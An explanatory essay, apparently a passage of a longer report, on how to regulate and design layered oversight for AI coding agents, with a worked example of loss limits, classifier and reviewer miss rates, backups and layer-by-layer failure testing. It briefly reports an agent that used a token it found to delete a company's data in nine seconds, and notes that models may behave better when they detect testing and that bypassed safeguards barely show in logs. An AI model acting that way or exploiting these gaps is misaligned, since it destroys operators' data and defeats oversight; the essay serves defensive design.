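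A law could require operators to test their systems with one safeguard disabled at a time. To test without approval prompts, the operator would make a copy of its system, approve every request automatically and have a tester issue the commands an agent is most likely to get wrong. The operator would pass if it could restore the copy within a set time, such as four hours, and no protected data had left it. It would then repeat the test with the prompts on and the classifier off, and do the same for each remaining safeguard.

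Such a test avoids a problem with most tests of AI models, which is that models may behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Here the tester issues the harmful commands directly, so the model's behaviour doesn't affect the result. The test would not show how often a real agent would issue those commands. It would also miss cases where several layers fail at once, unless the law required operators to disable likely combinations of layers, such as all those that use one password.

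Lawmakers would have to decide how much loss is acceptable, which would differ between a bakery and a hospital. They would also have to prevent companies from testing a well-protected copy of a system and running a different version. A general law would therefore probably work better if it required operators in each sector to set and justify a loss limit, and show an inspector that their system stays within it. The resulting paperwork would report the result of an experiment.

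Requiring a particular device is easier but may achieve less. Spangler reports that New York's governor has said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". A kill switch is useful against an agent that does harm slowly and visibly. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so nobody would have pressed the switch in time.

### Who counts as the designer?

Sweden's rule for roads returns responsibility to the designers when users don't follow the rules. This is hard to apply to AI because no single company designs the whole system. At PocketOS, Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor had built the agent, Railway had decided how deletion worked, and the company's founder had created the access token. Each could have prevented or reduced the damage, but could also argue that another might have done so.

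The AI Act puts most design duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. An operator takes on these duties if it rebrands a high-risk system, modifies it substantially or turns another system to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A company that connects a general-purpose agent to its own hiring process could therefore legally become the provider without writing any code. Shifting the duties makes sense when the operator's choice creates the danger. But the operator may not be able to inspect the model or change the agent's permission system, so it could be responsible for safeguards it can't fix.

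PIARC's road manual defines the system's providers more broadly, including lawmakers, licensing authorities, emergency services and employers that provide vehicles. Many organisations do affect safety, but when they all share a duty, each can easily neglect it.

A workable rule would probably make each company responsible for the layers it can change. Railway would be responsible for a deletion that takes effect immediately, Cursor for an agent that uses a token it happens to find, and PocketOS for giving a token more power than the job needed. The operator would also be responsible for testing the combination, because only the operator can see all the layers together. Few small operators have anyone who could run such a test, but their suppliers could provide much of the protection by making deletions recoverable by default, so that a firm that never reads the documentation still gets a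 backup its agent can't delete.

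## How would one design such oversight for a real deployment?

To show how the layers fit together, this section uses an invented company with 60 engineers that sells appointment software to dental clinics. Its coding agents fix bugs, release new versions and correct mistakes in live bookings. Only the detection rates below are measured. The other figures, including the company's limits, the number of dangerous attempts and the share of damage it can undo, are assumptions that a real operator would replace with its own figures.

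### Losses first, then authority

The company's managers start by listing four losses it can't bear: any disclosure of treatment records, the loss of more than an hour of bookings, an outage of more than four hours, and more than $500 in wrong payments. They set the outage limit at four hours because a clinic can work from a printed list for a morning. The list leaves out causes because losing bookings does a clinic the same harm whether an agent or an engineer deleted them.

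For each loss, the company checks that at least two layers guard against it, at least one of which works outside the agent. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents that manage live computer clusters, applies the same standard to every threat it considers. It reports no success rates or costs, so the standard is a sensible minimum but unproven.

Each agent's authority then depends on how well the damage it might do can be limited or undone. The test agent works on a copy of the system filled with invented patients, so it can do almost anything. The release agent can change the live software, but each new version goes to 1% of clinics for an hour first, and the old version stays ready. The data agent can correct live bookings for one clinic at a time, because the company backs them up every hour and has practised restoring them. It sees patient ID numbers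 instead of names. No agent can open treatment records, because a disclosure could not be undone.

An agent's authority can grow or shrink as its safeguards change. If the company starts backing up every ten minutes, it might let the data agent work on several clinics at once. If a practice restore fails, the agent loses its live access until someone has fixed the backup.

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners, also published by the Australian Signals Directorate as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), similarly recommends widening an agent's access in stages and reducing it after failures. But it also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Editing live bookings would qualify only if the company's limits keep mistakes small, so the company needs evidence that they do.

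### Four tiers for an agent

The company sorts its controls into four tiers modelled on the American road hierarchy.

| Tier | On the road | For the company's agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove dangerous access | Barrier between opposing lanes | No route to treatment records, backups or the agents' own permissions |
| 2. Limit the size and speed of actions | Narrow lanes, raised crossings | One clinic at a time, ten deletions an hour, $500 in payments a day |
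| 3. Separate action from effect in time | Traffic signals | A week to undo deletions, hourly backups, a ten-minute wait for outgoing messages |
| 4. Warn people | Signs, rumble strips | Approval of plans, prompts for a few serious actions, written instructions |

The third tier is the loosest match, because a traffic signal keeps two road users apart, while a delay gives people time to cancel or reverse an action. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes ways to roll back actions among an agent's basic components, though few published designs have them.

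*Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a case, with no attacker involved, where the second tier would help. An agent makes an incident worse by repeatedly restarting a program when the fault is in a database elsewhere. A limit of three restarts an hour would give an engineer time to find the fault.

A classifier is like automatic emergency braking, which works without the driver's help but only if it recognises the danger. It has no obvious place in the table because the hierarchy covers roads, not cars.

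Hopwood and colleagues suggest that road agencies give proposed projects points according to their tier when deciding what to build first. The company could rank its safety work the same way, so that narrowing an access token's permissions comes before rewriting a warning.

Some companies already combine tiers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three Anthropic customers. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands outright. The software company Gusto sends agents' requests through a separate system that keeps the agents' permissions narrow. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let the classifier approve messages to other people, which can't reliably be unsent. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, so they are better evidence of what customers do than of how well it works.

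### An expected violation rate for each layer

The company next writes down how often it expects people or agents to get past each layer, so it can compare those estimates with what happens later.

| Layer | Expected failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Misses 17% of dangerous actions | Measured on 52 real cases |
| Human reviewers | Miss 95% of what the classifier missed | Measured with paid testers, who missed 110 of 116 |
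| Limits, undo and backups | Leave 5% of the remaining actions impossible to reverse | Assumed |
| Written instructions | Not counted | No dependable rate |

The reviewers' 5% catch rate is also roughly what Anthropic's testers managed after 50 or more prompts. That rate was measured on commands the classifier had missed, so it already accounts for people and the classifier tending to miss the same things.

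The assumption that 95% of actions are recoverable is demanding. It would hold if the limits and backups covered 97% of the actions that get through and worked 98% of the time. If someone switched them off for two weeks of the year and nobody noticed, the recoverable share would fall to about 91%.

### How many lasting losses would remain?

Suppose the agents make 100 dangerous attempts a year that their access allows. The classifier misses 17. Reviewers catch 5% of these, or about one, so about 16 take effect. If 95% of those are recoverable, about 0.8 lasting losses remain each year (16 × 0.05), or roughly four every five years. If only half are recoverable, about eight remain.

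| Checks on each action | Take effect per year | Lasting losses if 95% are recoverable | Lasting losses if 50% are recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and reviewers | 16 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Classifier alone | 17 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Human approval alone | 86 | 4 | 43 |
| None | 100 | 5 | 50 |

Human approval alone does little because people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. A company with no checks but good recovery (top right of the table) would have five lasting losses a year, fewer than the eight at a company with both checks but poor recovery (bottom middle). Checks are still worth having because, without them, a company would have to recover from 95 incidents a year instead of about 15, and some of those would interrupt its customers' work.

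Even 0.8 lasting losses a year would be far too many if one could be a disclosure of treatment records, so the company removes access to those records before it calculates anything. The losses that are still possible should be ones it can bear, such as a mistaken email to one clinic.

The result also depends on how clearly users write their requests. At the 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues found for vague requests, about 77 attempts would take effect, and nearly four would cause lasting losses even if 95% were recoverable.

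The number of attempts is hard to estimate from a log of blocked actions. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, as in Anthropic's own test, a session with 25 harmless actions has almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Gusto could therefore see this figure even if there were no dangerous attempts. The company would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to find out how many blocks were justified.

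This calculation has the same form as the chemical industry's layer of protection analysis, and it too works only if the layers are independent. Where layers depend on each other, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends fault tree analysis, which maps how failures combine but requires special tools and expertise. If the company lacks these, it can at least look for common causes of failure.

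Published estimates for AI systems also rely on assumptions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) assigns the three layers of a caregiver robot success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, and states that the purpose is not to certify a real deployment. The dental company should treat its own 0.8 the same way, as an estimate more useful for comparing designs than for predicting next year's losses.

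### Switching off one layer at a time

The company would have less than one lasting loss a year, so it would learn very slowly by waiting for accidents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that engineers instead cause failures deliberately, which is called fault injection, because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), fault injection in live services grew out of Netflix's tests of its own systems. The joint guidance also recommends such tests for agents.

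The company can test a copy of its system with one layer off at a time, even if no law requires it. An engineer writes roughly 60 dangerous actions based on the list of losses and past incidents, and uses the same set in every run. With the classifier off, for example, all of them reach the limits and backups. The design passes if none of the four listed losses occurs.

Sixty test actions is a useful number because 59 successful recoveries in a row would give the company about 95% confidence that at least 95% of such actions are recoverable. Ten in a row would give the same confidence only that at least about 74% are. Both figures assume that the test actions resemble the ones agents will take.

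A test that measures only one kind of failure can miss a layer's value. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems to test the software that carries out an agent's actions. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the full set of safeguards allowed no duplicate actions, while each of three simpler versions allowed 117.

Xu then removed the safeguard that checks with the target system, after a crash, whether an action has taken effect. There were still no duplicate actions, so counting only duplicates would have made this safeguard look useless. But in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened, so an engineer would have to investigate each one. Xu tested a single program on constructed cases, so the rates may not apply elsewhere, but the company should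 check every run for every loss on its list.

Switching off a layer can also give a misleading estimate of its contribution. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) studied a four-stage filter for agents' tool calls. Removing the stage that judges borderline cases changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on what happened to the cases it would have judged. The researchers then left the stage running but held its verdict constant, and found that the verdict could change at most 152 decisions. Replacing the stage with a much stronger classifier made little difference, because the surrounding rules rarely let its verdict affect the result.

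The company can run the 60 actions twice, once with the classifier's verdict fixed at "allow" and once with it fixed at "block". If the results are the same, the verdict doesn't affect them, and buying a better classifier would waste money. The company can then simultaneously switch off any layers that share a password, a supplier or an administrator.

### What should the company log?

For each action, the log needs to record who asked for it, which credentials the agent used, which safeguards ran, their settings and verdicts, and whether anyone later reversed the action. The record of what changed should come from the database itself, as it did in Xu's tests, because the agent's account may be incomplete. The guidance also advises preventing agents from writing to these logs and having a person review any request to delete them.

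Even a detailed log may not reveal that a safeguard has failed. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues caused ten kinds of fault in five multi-agent systems and asked AI models to identify the kind of fault from the logs. The best model was right 24.8% of the time. A bypassed safeguard was almost impossible to detect, even when the model could compare the log with one from a normal run. The log recorded that the request had passed the check, just as it would for a harmless request.

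The company should therefore also test its safeguards. Each month, it could send the classifier 20 dangerous commands that cannot run. At a 17% miss rate, the classifier should miss three or four. Eight or more misses would happen by chance in only about one month in 80, so the company should investigate if it sees that many. It would also need to change the commands regularly and keep them similar to those its agents propose.

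### When the same violation happens again

The company can use the expected rates to decide when violations call for a new design. It might require one after three similar violations in three months, or after a single violation that came close to causing a listed loss. These thresholds are also assumptions, and a company with more agents would need to adjust them.

Suppose engineers keep giving the data agent an administrator's token because the narrow token can't restart the payment service. A new token that can restart that service and do nothing else would work better than a reminder, because the engineers already know the rule and still have to restart the service. They could then do their work without breaking the rule, and an agent that misused the token could do much less damage.

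While someone builds the new token, the company should reduce the agent's permissions. The guidance recommends automatic restrictions on an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The company could apply the same idea to violations by people, but if every report leads to a long loss of access, engineers will stop reporting or use a personal account. So the restriction should be narrow, and the redesign should have a deadline, such as two weeks. Afterwards, the company repeats the layer tests, because the new token may open a route that the old design closed.

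### Which rules stay, and who answers for them?

Some written rules can become technical limits. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that an agent's operating procedure must become permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive. Baracaldo distinguishes precise rules from vague ones. The company can enforce a precise rule, such as "Never delete a backup," by withholding access. For a vague rule, such as "Be polite to clinics," the best available option may be an instruction to the agent, perhaps with a model checking its messages.

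People still need a few rules where design can't reach:

- Engineers state the scope of a task before the agent starts.
- Nobody uses a personal AI account for the company's work.
- A second engineer agrees before anyone widens an agent's access, and the wider access expires automatically.
- Anyone who finds or causes a violation reports it, without penalty unless they were reckless.

The guidance advises organisations to define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. In the example, the head of engineering is accountable for the loss limits and the layers as a whole. Each layer has a named owner who tests it and responds to repeated violations. Engineers are accountable for the tasks they set and for deliberate recklessness.

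An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". This is reasonable for someone who chooses to let an agent work on live systems. But an engineer can't create a week-long undo period in the middle of a task, so the company is responsible if there isn't one. The company can record these duties in a safety case, a document that explains why a deployment is safe enough and gives the evidence for that. Each claim in it should be listed with a test that would show if it were false.

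### Cost, delay and small operators

In Xu's tests, rejecting requests without valid permission stopped all 100 unauthorised actions and did not measurably slow the software. Adding permanent records roughly halved its speed, and with the full set of safeguards it ran at about one-seventh of its unprotected speed.

That figure overstates the delay users would notice, because Xu replayed recorded model responses, which left out the time a model takes to choose an action. If the model takes five seconds to choose an action, and the safeguards lengthen the action itself from 10 to 70 milliseconds, the whole step takes only about 1% longer. A more serious problem may be that safeguards sometimes stop legitimate work. Xu's software did not mark an action as complete without evidence, so when faults prevented it from saving that evidence, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved.

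Careful human review is probably the layer that takes the most staff time. If reading every prompt took each of the company's 60 engineers 50 minutes a day, the total would be 50 hours a day, or 11,000 hours over a year of 220 working days. Even if they caught all 100 dangerous attempts, each catch would take 110 hours. The company would do better to spend some of that time on backups and practice restores, and to save careful review for the few actions it can't undo.

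Fewer prompts may also increase output. Anthropic reports that business users who let its classifier review actions submit about 25% more code changes. They chose that mode themselves, so they may have been heavier users already, and the number of changes doesn't measure their quality. The classifier uses some extra computing, which Anthropic no longer charges for on most of its subscription plans.

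A firm of five people can't run 60 test actions for every layer or follow much of the joint guidance, such as requiring agents to prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals simpler advice: use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It described an agent that had removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a user's request. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

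If a small firm wants an agent to work on live systems, it should probably start with a backup that the agent can't reach, and restore it once to test it. Next, it should probably get a narrow token that expires and a hosting provider that delays deletions. It can then leave the supplier's classifier on and add more when it has time. A warning is a poor substitute for the backup, even as an interim measure, and most firms can afford a backup from the start.

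Suppose the small firm's agents make five dangerous attempts a year and nobody reviews them. With the same classifier, the firm could expect a lasting loss about once every 24 years if 95% of the actions that get through are recoverable, and once every two or three years if only half are.
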